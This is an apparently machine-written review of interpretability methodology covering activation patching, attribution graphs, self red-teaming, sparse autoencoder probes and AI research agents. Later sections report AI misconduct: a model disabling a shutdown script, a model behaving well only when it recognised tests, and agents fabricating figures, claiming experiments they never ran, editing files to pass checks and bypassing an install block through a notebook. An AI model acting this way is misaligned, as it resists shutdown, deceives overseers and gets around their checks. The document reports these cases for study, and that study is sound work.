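In the last comparison, the researchers removed each task's circuit from the model. For all four tasks, this did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the documentation circuit no longer did distinctly more damage than removing a random one. For indirect objects and later years, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model, but only when the researchers replaced activations with values from a prompt with different key words, not when they set activations to zero. They concluded that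 the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to establish its quality.

### Patching one direction

Researchers can also patch a single direction in the activations and leave the rest unchanged. This tests more precisely whether one direction represents a concept, but it can create an effect that the model does not normally produce.

A network with three internal units shows how. Given an input *x*, it sets the first unit to *x*, the second to 0 and the third to *x*. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third:

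2 × 0 + *x* = *x*

The network uses only the third unit. The first contains the input, but nothing reads it. The output depends on the second, but that unit is always zero. Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines the first two units equally, using the activations for another input, *x*′. The patch changes each of these units by (*x*′ − *x*)/2, and the output becomes

2 × (*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x*′.

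The model behaves exactly as if its input had changed, although it does not use the patched direction in its normal calculation. Fresh inputs would not reveal the mistake, because the patch works for every *x*. A method that searches for the direction with the strongest effect could easily choose this one.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) called this an interpretability illusion. It reported examples from indirect object identification and factual recall, along with one case where patching a direction did seem to identify the right feature. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition also covers explanations most people would find reasonable, and attributed the reported illusions to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

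The dispute is partly about what the patch is supposed to show. A researcher can use the direction to control the model, since patching it changes the output as intended, but the claim that the model normally uses the direction needs another test. In the example, the researcher could patch only the second unit, the part of the direction that the output depends on. Its value is 0 for both inputs, so the output would not change and the claim would fail.

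### Attribution graphs and planned rhymes

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how a model produces a particular answer. The method uses transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate each MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph shows how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output. In the version later researchers used on open models, the calculation takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the graph does not show why the model attends where it does.

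A graph like this is a detailed hypothesis about one prompt. To test it, researchers change features in the original model and check whether the predicted effects follow. For example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for the planned word, "rabbit", was active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead, with different words leading up to the rhyme.

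Anthropic has said its researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. This makes it less likely that they saw planning because they hoped to. But they reported the expectation together with the result, so readers have to trust that the expectation came first. The intervention is stronger evidence of planning, since it could have left the line unchanged.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen works at Anthropic and Hanna did the work in its fellowship programme, so this was not an independent check, but the models and code are public.

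Hanna and Ameisen define planning as having an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to write that word and to write a context that suits it. They reject the weaker standard of earlier studies, which counted a model as planning if a probe could predict later words from its activations. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its next several outputs although the task needs no plan. They also report experimental evidence against treating a successful probe as a sign of planning.

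The simplest task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate a word such as "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a".

The researchers first examined the graphs by hand, then wrote a rule for finding planning features automatically. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either made the expected noun more likely or had that noun in at least five of its ten top-activating texts. Setting these features to zero in cases a model got right made it less likely to write "an", while multiplying them by five in cases it got wrong made "an" more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", perhaps because the models favour "a" by default.

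A control experiment made the same changes to random features active at the same position. Setting these features to zero sometimes also harmed performance, but multiplying them did not improve it. The improvement from multiplying the hypothesized features is therefore better evidence than the harm from zeroing them, because a random change is less likely to correct a model's mistakes than to cause new ones.

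Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature directly raises the logit of "an", without affecting any other features. They repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, which would have made no difference if the influence were entirely direct. The effects became much weaker, so part of the influence must pass through other features. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. They reply that they found similar features when models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, where this explanation is less plausible. They had less success with a third task, choosing between "el" and "la" in Spanish.

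The couplets gave a different result. The researchers collected 985 first lines and had each model complete them, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Then, at the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. In the larger models this produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features do influence the final word. They chose the strength of the intervention by trial and error, so the exact figure is exploratory.

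To test whether the models also prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines. If a model had adapted the altered line to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the altered line than when completing the original. When steered towards the new rhyme, the models produced it about equally often in both. Larger models sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", but the features responsible appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

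The study therefore found the first part of planning in couplets but little of the second part, which Lindsey and colleagues had reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models differ in size and training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that the finding about Claude does not hold for language models in general. Outside researchers cannot run the couplet test on Claude because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

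## Trying to refute one's own hypothesis

A researcher can preregister a prediction, test it on new prompts and confirm it with an intervention, and still have the wrong hypothesis, because another explanation predicted the same result. Self red-teaming means looking for evidence or rival explanations that would refute one's own hypothesis.

In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda describes three modes of research. When he is confirming, he has a guess about what a model is doing and runs experiments that should succeed if the guess is right. When he is red-teaming, the experiments have gone so well that he suspects wishful thinking, and he looks for an experiment that would show the guess to be wrong or too simple. When he is "gaining surface area", he is confused about a system and plots whatever might be informative. He credits this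 undirected work with his biggest insights.

Confirming a hypothesis in Nanda's sense differs from testing it in a confirmatory phase. He may run his experiments on the data that suggested the hypothesis, and he picks them because he expects them to work. If they would also work under a rival explanation, even ten successes won't show which explanation is right.

### A procedure

In his 2025 advice to researchers, Nanda says that simply trying harder to be sceptical doesn't work very well. His more specific suggestions, together with those of his team at Google DeepMind, amount to a procedure:

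1. List rival explanations, starting with the simple and boring ones.
2. Find an observation on which a rival and the favoured explanation disagree.
3. Run the cheapest such test first.
4. Compare the result with the strongest simple baseline.
5. Ask someone outside the project to attack what is left.

Nanda says that one of the most common reasons he dismisses a paper is that he can see a boring explanation the authors didn't test. In the interview, he says researchers should be able to think of four hypotheses in five minutes, while remembering that all of them are probably wrong.

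For the second step, he suggests asking whether the result was more likely under hypothesis A or hypothesis B. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(result | A) / P(result | B).

If hypotheses A and B both give the result a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result doesn't favor either hypothesis, however well the experiment went. If A gives it a 90% chance and B only 10%, the ratio is 9. Someone who was sure that one of the two was right, and had thought them equally likely, should now be 90% confident in A.

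An investigation in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* shows the first three steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that the machine would shut down before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. One explanation is that the model wanted to keep running. A less alarming one is that it had two conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. Collecting more cases of sabotage wouldn't have distinguished between these explanations, since both predict them. But they predict different behaviour if the prompt says that shutdown takes priority over everything else. The DeepMind team made that change, and the model always complied.

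This test took almost no effort, and the team stopped there without using any interpretability tools. The result is strong evidence against a powerful drive to keep running, but weaker evidence against a slight preference that a clear order overrides.

The fourth step matters because researchers often produce a number and assume it is large. Nanda's example is someone who never checks what the number would be after shuffling the data or guessing at random. Random controls are the minimum. If the claim is that a new method is useful, the researcher should compare it with the best simple method available and put as much effort into that method as into their own.

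The last step helps because researchers get attached to their ideas. Dan Braun, a reader from outside the team, made the comment that led to the reanalysis of the maze project's regression. Nanda recommends asking a mentor or another researcher, and says that asking a language model is easy and can work too.

Researchers can also try to refute a hypothesis too early. Nanda warns that people who are too sceptical during exploration never follow up promising but unproven ideas, and so don't find the experiments that would test them.

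### A language designed to break a rule

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to break a rule for predicting when a small transformer will learn to continue repeated patterns by induction. Induction relies on a previous-token head, so the rule raises an alarm when a head's score for previous-token attention reaches 0.10. In 30 networks that differed only in their random seed, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the way through training. The networks learned induction in almost the same order as their alarms came, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

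To be useful, the rule must also raise no alarm in networks that never learn induction. Howe trained ten networks on text without repetition, where induction doesn't help with prediction, and the rule raised no false alarms. But Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form in these networks anyway, and it didn't. A network could predict the next token in this artificial language from the current one, so the head wouldn't have improved its predictions. Without that head, the rule was very unlikely to raise a false alarm, so the test was a weak one.

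Howe therefore built a second language, in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. In this language, the head is useful whether or not the network learns induction. Howe preregistered the prediction that the rule would fail, and the rule raised a false alarm in all 10 networks that could not learn induction.

The same preregistration included a combined rule, which requires both the previous-token head and early signs of copying in the model's output at the same moment. It raised no false alarms in those 10 networks. In 10 others that did learn induction, it predicted the order perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Ten silent networks don't prove that the combined rule is reliable, because a true false-alarm rate of up to

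1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

would still produce no false alarms in ten networks at least 5% of the time. Howe had also tried two other trap languages that didn't work, one because the networks couldn't learn it and the other because induction developed too slowly. The final language shows that the original rule can fail, but it can't show how often the rule would fail on ordinary text.

Howe next attacked the 975-step warning itself. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so a fixed number of steps could not be right in general. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the ability, which gives

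time of ability ≈ time of alarm / 0.843 ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm.

This repair was exploratory because it was based on the same runs. Howe labelled it that way, fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm, and then tested the repaired rule separately on five networks with a new learning rate. All five fell within the range, but with so few networks, the range might still miss fairly often.

Howe lists 11 failed rules, predictions and design choices. One was a detector for sudden generalisation in other small networks that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a preregistered test it raised false alarms and responded mostly to an intervention Howe had used to shift the timing. The study covers only small networks and, for language, a single ability. The preregistrations are in Howe's own repository, so the commit history is the only evidence that the attempts at refutation came in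 the order described.

### Gains that disappeared against better baselines

Howe's attacks followed a plan. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) discovered one by one that their encouraging results had simpler explanations.

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, a probe built from a few of their features should need less training data than an ordinary probe on the raw activations and cope better with wrong labels. Kantamneni and Engels, writing as Subhash and Josh, first reported some support for this after a two-week project on more than 60 datasets. Their probes beat the best ordinary method 27% of the time when they varied the amount of training data, and 35% of the time when there was very little. When they corrupted many of the labels, the figure rose above 60%. They called the probes a useful addition to a practitioner's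 toolkit and, in the post's original title, good for "Absolutely something!"

The paper, which expanded the study to 113 datasets, came to the opposite conclusion. In a retrospective, Subhash and Josh, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describe three results that had misled them:

| Early result | Tougher comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The new probes won on some very noisy datasets | Choose between methods on validation data, not by their test scores | They could no longer reliably pick the better method |
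| Features revealed a flaw in a dataset of human and AI text | Run an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and see where it is most active | The ordinary probe revealed the same flaw |
| Combining features from the whole text raised the win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% | Let the ordinary probe use the whole text too | The win rate fell to 8.7% |

The first result came from taking the best test score, which leaks test data in the same way as using that data to choose a probe's layer. Adding a second probe then seems to help even when it is no better than the first. The paper instead measures what a practitioner would gain from the new probes. It picks the best ordinary method on validation data and records its test score, then repeats the process with the new probes included. With plenty of balanced data, the process picked the new probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score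 fell slightly.

The second result was flawed because AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, so a feature active mainly on punctuation could separate them from human texts fairly well. Subhash and Josh had thought that only a sparse autoencoder could reveal this. Their supervisor, Nanda, suggested checking an ordinary probe, and they were surprised that it worked.

The third comparison was unfair because one method could use the whole text and the other only its last token. Some advantage remained after the correction, but the win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%, or from roughly 12 wins to 5 on 60 datasets.

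The researchers write that the reversals were discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" This makes the negative result more credible, since they hoped for the opposite. But a negative result can also have a mundane explanation. In the comments on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, one reader argued that the researchers should not have used the same layer for every task. If a concept is easier to read at a different layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues at the layer used, while a probe limited to a few features can't. The paper used the layer where the ordinary methods did best. Someone replied that this did favour those methods somewhat, but doubted that it made much difference.

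The paper's one surviving positive result may also have a simpler explanation. A single feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled for grammar. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the feature agreed with the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. But the original labels all count as wrong there by definition, so a probe that has learned the labels well should do badly, and a coin toss would score 50%. Over all the sentences, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right. Comparing the feature with a weaker probe that matches its overall accuracy on the original labels would show whether it captures anything special about grammar.

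Conclusions about sparse autoencoders may also depend on the task. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines beat them at steering models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines.

### Requiring three effects at once

A researcher can also build the attack into the definition of success. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect grammatical errors and make a model treat the sentence as less likely. They used pairs of sentences that differ by one word, one grammatical and one not, covering 13 kinds of grammatical rule in six models. They picked the sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, set them to zero, and required three effects in the same layer:

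| Required effect of removing the features | Rival explanation it addresses | Passes out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical sentences become more likely, by more than after removing random features | Any ablation would do this | 59 |
| Grammatical sentences stay almost as likely as before | The features affect fluency in general | 12 |
| The effect is greater on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones | The features affect both kinds equally | 15 |
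| All three together | | 1 |

The 78 cases are the 13 rules in each of the six models, and a pass was counted only if it also satisfied the statistical test. If the researchers had required only the first effect, they could have reported success in three quarters of the cases. The only case that passed everything was in GPT-2 small, and it is doubtful because the paper's detailed results for GPT-2 show no rule passing all three.

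Two of the criteria also have problems. The published formula for the third compares how likely the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are after the ablation, not how much the ablation changed each likelihood. Five rules fail this criterion in the detailed GPT-2 results. For four of them, the ablation raised the likelihood of the ungrammatical sentences more, on average, than that of the grammatical ones. For the fifth, it lowered both, but lowered the ungrammatical sentences' likelihood less. The second criterion requires that removing the chosen features affect grammatical sentences no more and no less than removing random features does. Irregular word forms therefore failed it even though removing the chosen features disturbed grammatical sentences less than removing random ones did, with average changes of 0.016 and 0.029.

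These problems make the count of one in 78 hard to interpret, but they don't fully undermine the main finding. For most rules in GPT-2, removing the features also affected the grammatical sentences by well over the permitted 0.05. Hardy and Padó also acknowledge that the fault may lie with the tool rather than the hypothesis. Their score may have picked the wrong features, the sparse autoencoders may have merged the right ones into others, or the model may spread the detection over several layers. The study is therefore evidence that these particular features aren't error detectors, but only weak evidence against the idea that models detect errors.

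### Useful methods and true explanations

The Google DeepMind team uses proxy tasks as a check on self-deception and wants the results of those tasks to be stated without relying on interpretability concepts. By this standard, showing that a feature affects the output and has a plausible label is weaker evidence than showing that a vector changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

The team arrived at this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it learned little in the first six months about whether sparse autoencoders were a path to interpretable representations, because nobody knew what a given amount of reconstruction error meant. It learned much more by testing a prediction that probes built on interpretable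 features would generalize better to new kinds of data. The prediction proved largely false, and the team made the research a lower priority. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that researchers weren't looking for.

Proxy tasks stand in for a more distant goal, so they need red-teaming too. A lie detector might do well on a benchmark because the models in it write "I should lie now" in their reasoning, but then miss a model that plans its deception more carefully. The team recommends regularly asking how a method could succeed on the task but fail at the real goal, and testing on different data.

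Even a good proxy task may not test the explanation. Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before release and found a rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team cites this work as a success achieved with a "highly incomplete understanding" of the model.

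The vector exposed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. The proposed explanation is that the model had been behaving well because it knew it was being tested. But subtracting a vector might also raise the rate of bad behaviour directly. Lindsey's team found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail, so stopping those remarks was not enough to cause it. If researchers then kept whichever vector produced the most blackmail, they would be selecting for the result they wanted to explain. The DeepMind team warns against optimising for that result. A better test of the explanation would choose the vector by how well it suppresses awareness of testing. It would then compare the vector with others of the same length, and check whether it also worsens behaviour in situations that the model has no reason to think are tests.

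Failure on a task doesn't refute an explanation. A commenter on the sparse-probing retrospective suggested that sparse autoencoders might faithfully capture the model's concepts, which may differ from those in the researchers' datasets. The autoencoders would then be accurate but still perform worse than ordinary probes.

The DeepMind team partly allows for this by separating projects that contribute a method from those that contribute understanding. It wants methods compared with baselines, but for projects that contribute understanding, the proxy task can be any non-trivial prediction that follows from the explanation. Such a prediction tests the explanation only to the extent that it rules out rival explanations, so the researcher returns to the second step of the procedure.

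### How common it is

Nanda estimated in 2025 that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. This is his opinion, and he gives no sample or criteria, though he has supervised many papers and reads many more. There seems to be no published count of how often interpretability researchers try to refute their own hypotheses.

Published papers are poor evidence because they contain only the attempts at refutation that the authors chose to report. An author can include three weak tests that the hypothesis passed and leave out a fourth that it failed. A paper like Howe's, in which the attempt at refutation succeeded, is harder to attribute to selective reporting, but such papers may be unusual.

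Readers learn more about what happened before publication from retrospectives. The researchers who wrote the first post on sparse probing published it before making the comparisons that reversed its conclusion, though they later put a correction at the top. Their supervisor suggested one of those comparisons. Redwood Research also came to regret how it had interpreted causal scrubbing scores after it had published them. In these cases the researchers did challenge their own work, but late and partly because other people prompted them.

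Nanda and the DeepMind team also advise researchers, in written guidance, to red-team their own work. Nanda is a mentor in MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers that produced the sparse-probing study. The guidance shows what influential supervisors ask for, and suggests that they don't expect researchers to do it unprompted.

Researchers who seriously try to refute their own ideas should often have to report negative results, so the number of such reports is another indication of how often they try. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found "surprisingly few negative results" on whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks, and knew of only two earlier papers. Their own paper later appeared in the proceedings of ICML, so a negative result like this can pass review at a leading conference. Nanda says he has had only positive feedback for publishing negative results,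 but he is one of the best-known people in the field, and a student with a single unpublished project may have more to lose.

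## Exploration and confirmation when AI agents do the research

An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next. Given a network to study, it can plot attention patterns, patch activations and write up a conclusion with little supervision. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain the components of six circuits from earlier papers. The agent called its interpretability tools 6,382 times over three rounds of analysis.

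Delegating experiments to AI agents suits exploration, where Nanda's rule is to get as much information per unit of time as possible. It also produces far more attempts than anyone will report. If 20 agents each test a different false hypothesis, and the tests are independent with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one agent reports a success. A researcher who ran the tests by hand would remember the failures, but one who delegates them may read only the successful report, and may not know which metrics or prompts the agent dropped before writing it.

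### Goodfire's experience

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* is a first-hand account by a company that sells interpretability work. In one trial, Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, the DNA model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA, which researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported. Goodfire describes other successes but gives no success rate.

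The company also found its agents biased towards optimism. Some took shortcuts. An agent that couldn't download a dataset, for instance, might draw a figure with the trend it expected to see. Others did something close to p-hacking, such as writing up the one input in 100 that gave a positive result, or calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines a classifier's precision and recall. If half of the cases are positive, a classifier that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives

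F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67,

so 0.5 can be worse than not looking at the data at all. Goodfire's third complaint is that agents mistake bugs for breakthroughs and accept an accuracy of 100% at face value. These admissions don't help the company sell its work, which makes them more credible than the successes.

Goodfire attributes the errors to the lack of an automatic check. A programming agent can run a test suite until everything passes, but no test suite can determine when a research agent should accept a null result. The company expects many of the errors to disappear as models improve.

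Goodfire likes to set several agents to work on one question, reasoning that the effort is worthwhile if one of them finds something useful and that agreement among them counts as replication. The first reason is sound for exploration. The second is weaker, because agents built on the same model share its tendencies, and any flaw in a shared prompt affects every agent that uses it.

### Experiments that never took place

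*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), from the University of Chicago, describes worse problems. Research agents claimed to have run ablation studies that their code did not contain, and claimed causal validation based on checks that were not causal. Tan gives an example from the indirect-object task in a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. The agent's validation step ran no experiment on the model and only checked whether a node of the circuit was in the list of nodes the agent had received as input. Any circuit drawn from that list would pass, whether or not it was correct.

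To look for such faults systematically, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a team of evaluating agents presented in *The Story is Not the Science*. The agents compare a project's plan, code and report, rerun the code, and try to replicate the project without seeing the report. The researchers applied them to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by research agents and 10 by people.

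One research agent looked for the indirect-object circuit and found one that kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that on average the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent wrote that the results strongly supported its hypothesis. Another proposed a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. A third, studying acronyms, scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported a correlation of 0.66, lower than the 0.72 on the full dataset.

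More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These totals exaggerate the problem because a project counted as failing a check if it failed in any one of three evaluation runs, and because the checks include minor faults such as duplicated code. People's projects also had faults, such as a published repository that lacked the code for two experiments in its paper.

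### An agent that has to test its hypotheses

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent called HyVE that must follow a fixed sequence of steps. They tested it on 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, so they knew the correct role of each of the 163 components. HyVE starts with a list of the components in the circuit and has to work out what each one does.

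For each component, HyVE first plans and runs an observation without interfering with the network. One network reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the outputs of that network's first MLP for different letters. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the others differed from each other by at most 0.07.

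The instructions then require a precise, falsifiable hypothesis, and HyVE proposed that the MLP detects whether the current letter is "x". Next, HyVE must plan an intervention and state the result it expects if the hypothesis is right. It chose to replace the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and vice versa, which should make the network count as if the letter had changed. The replacements had 97% and 99% of the full effect.

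HyVE must treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. After a refutation, it returns to the hypothesis step with the failed hypothesis on record. If three hypotheses fail, it keeps the latest as a tentative explanation and moves on. At the end, it gives each component one of five role labels and a short description, and describes the whole network's task. Two language models scored the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower score.

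| Model behind HyVE | Correct role labels | Role descriptions (0 to 1) | Role descriptions without the validation step | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 0.53 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 0.45 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 25% | 62% |

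The role labels are less impressive than they look. Here, 72 of the 120 MLPs are "mappers" and 32 of the 43 attention components are "aggregators", so always choosing the most common label for each component type would be right for (72 + 32) / 163 ≈ 64% of components. The task descriptions reveal little about the mechanism, because HyVE also sees example inputs and outputs and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with the mechanism. The role descriptions are the best measure, and their highest score is 0.59.

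Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. People judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini had scored highest on the small networks, but it did worst here because it often treated a signal in the logit lens as proof that a component mattered.

### Whether the loop separates the phases

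HyVE meets one of the two conditions for a confirmatory test, because it states its hypothesis and the expected result before the intervention. It doesn't meet the other, because its instructions don't reserve any inputs for validation, so it may test a hypothesis on the same examples that suggested it. The instructions also don't require a numerical pass mark, and the same agent proposes the hypothesis and judges the result.

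Returning to the hypothesis step after a refutation is good exploration, but each new hypothesis is another chance for a wrong one to pass its test by luck. If each wrong hypothesis had a 20% chance of passing, and the tests were independent, at least one of three would pass about 49% of the time.

Running an experiment on fresh inputs doesn't help if the experiment doesn't test the hypothesis. For a network that detects spam words, HyVE proposed that an MLP combines information from earlier words. It planned to patch the MLP's output at the spam words and ablate one neuron, which wouldn't show whether the MLP uses earlier words. People rated such plans from 0 to 2 for how well they tested the hypothesis, and the averages ranged from 0.71 for Qwen to 1.71 for GPT-5.4.

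It is therefore safer to count the whole loop as exploration. A researcher could then freeze the final hypothesis, the code and a success threshold, check that the experiment could refute the hypothesis, and run it once on inputs the agent has never used.

HyVE's structure still helps. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without the fixed steps, it intervened on the network in only 15 of them. It relied on observation in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the network in the other four. Its task descriptions were as accurate as HyVE's, so a reader who checked only the descriptions would not have noticed the missing experiments.

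### Circuits the model already knew

A research agent that rediscovers a published circuit may be recalling it from memory. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.1 looked competitive with human experts when tested on published circuits. But when the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run any experiments, it listed the groups of heads, the layer and number of each head, and what each group does.

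A published circuit is not held-out data for a model trained on the paper. An agent can pass the replication test by reciting the right answer instead of working it out, so a pass is poor evidence that it can do research. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

The problem was easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, rarely used the original paper's terms, and made mistakes. It could also guess roughly how another circuit worked without admitting to any knowledge of it. Researchers have explained only a few behaviours in this much detail, so an agent has few plausible answers to choose from.

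To test whether Claude used the experimental evidence, the researchers mixed scrambled results with the real ones. Claude's accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell substantially. Memory alone can't explain the drop, since an agent that only recited the answer would do equally well on pure noise. The steady accuracy below 70% is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or may still have detected the pattern despite the noise.

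Another weakness of replication tests is that the published answer may be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent disagreed. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They use the size of this change as a distance between heads, and score a grouping higher when heads are close to others in their group and far from the rest. For the indirect-object circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The measure can check which heads belong together but not the description of what they do.

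Researchers can also choose circuits that the agent is unlikely to know. Khan and colleagues left indirect object identification out of their benchmark and took the Llama circuit from a paper that appeared after the models' reported training cutoff. Bai and colleagues suspect that memory also explains why one agent declared strong support for a circuit with −4.2% performance.

### Second checkers, hidden data and logs

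Goodfire uses other agents as critics. Some review a finished experiment, and others watch it in progress and can intervene. In one case, GPT-5 spotted an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The company still describes human checking as the main bottleneck.

MechEvalAgent is the best-documented checker. It caught 67 of the 87 faults that human reviewers found and reported 51 that they had not. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, only one reviewed each project, and some disagreements were about what the checklist meant, so an unknown share of the 51 may not be real faults. Agreement with the reviewers fell from above 80% for the full system to about 45% for versions that could not see the code or could not run it. The full system usually took under half an hour on an agent's project and about an hour on a person's, while the reviewers needed 2.2 hours on average.

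A checking agent can have the same faults as a research agent. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and tracked changes. Goodfire saw agents get around a block on installing software by running the command through a notebook. A researcher should therefore keep held-out data where the agent has no access and run the frozen test separately, since telling the agent not to look at the data may not stop it.

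Logs make it possible to count unreported attempts. People tend to leave dead ends out of their papers, but an agent can record every run with almost no extra effort. *MechEvalAgent* proposes that research agents publish these dead ends along with their plans, code and report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how much such records help on AI systems that do machine-learning research in general. Its classifier caught 32% of the projects that had reported only their best results when it had the paper alone, and 67% when it also had the logs and code. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects in both cases.

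*Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that an agent's caution cannot guarantee valid statistics. It proposes selective replay, a method meant to detect selective reporting and correct the p-value for it.

Fixing the decision rule in advance may matter as much as fixing the analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result came closest to a given hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but one agent's verdicts did. In one run it loosened the significance threshold, and in another it set aside a test that its own analysis required. A script that compares the result with a recorded pass mark would prevent this.

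### A preregistration template

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for preregistering behavioural experiments that use language models in place of human participants. To show why it is needed, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates towards it, as it does people's. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than researchers usually see in people.

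The template's most unusual requirement is a pilot history. Researchers have to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Someone who tried 15 prompts has done nothing wrong, but may have picked the one that gave the expected result. Most of the template adapts easily to interpretability:

| Requirement | In Vaccaro's template | For an interpretability agent |
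|---|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings | The models under test | The network under study and the research agent |
| Full prompts | Instructions to the models under test | Test prompts and the agent's own instructions |
| Pilot history | Prompts and models already tried | Every hypothesis, metric and intervention tried, taken from the logs |
| Staged design | Rules for changing the task after a pilot | How many times the agent may replace a refuted hypothesis |
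| Attestation | Data collection has not begun | Neither the researcher nor an agent has used the held-out inputs |

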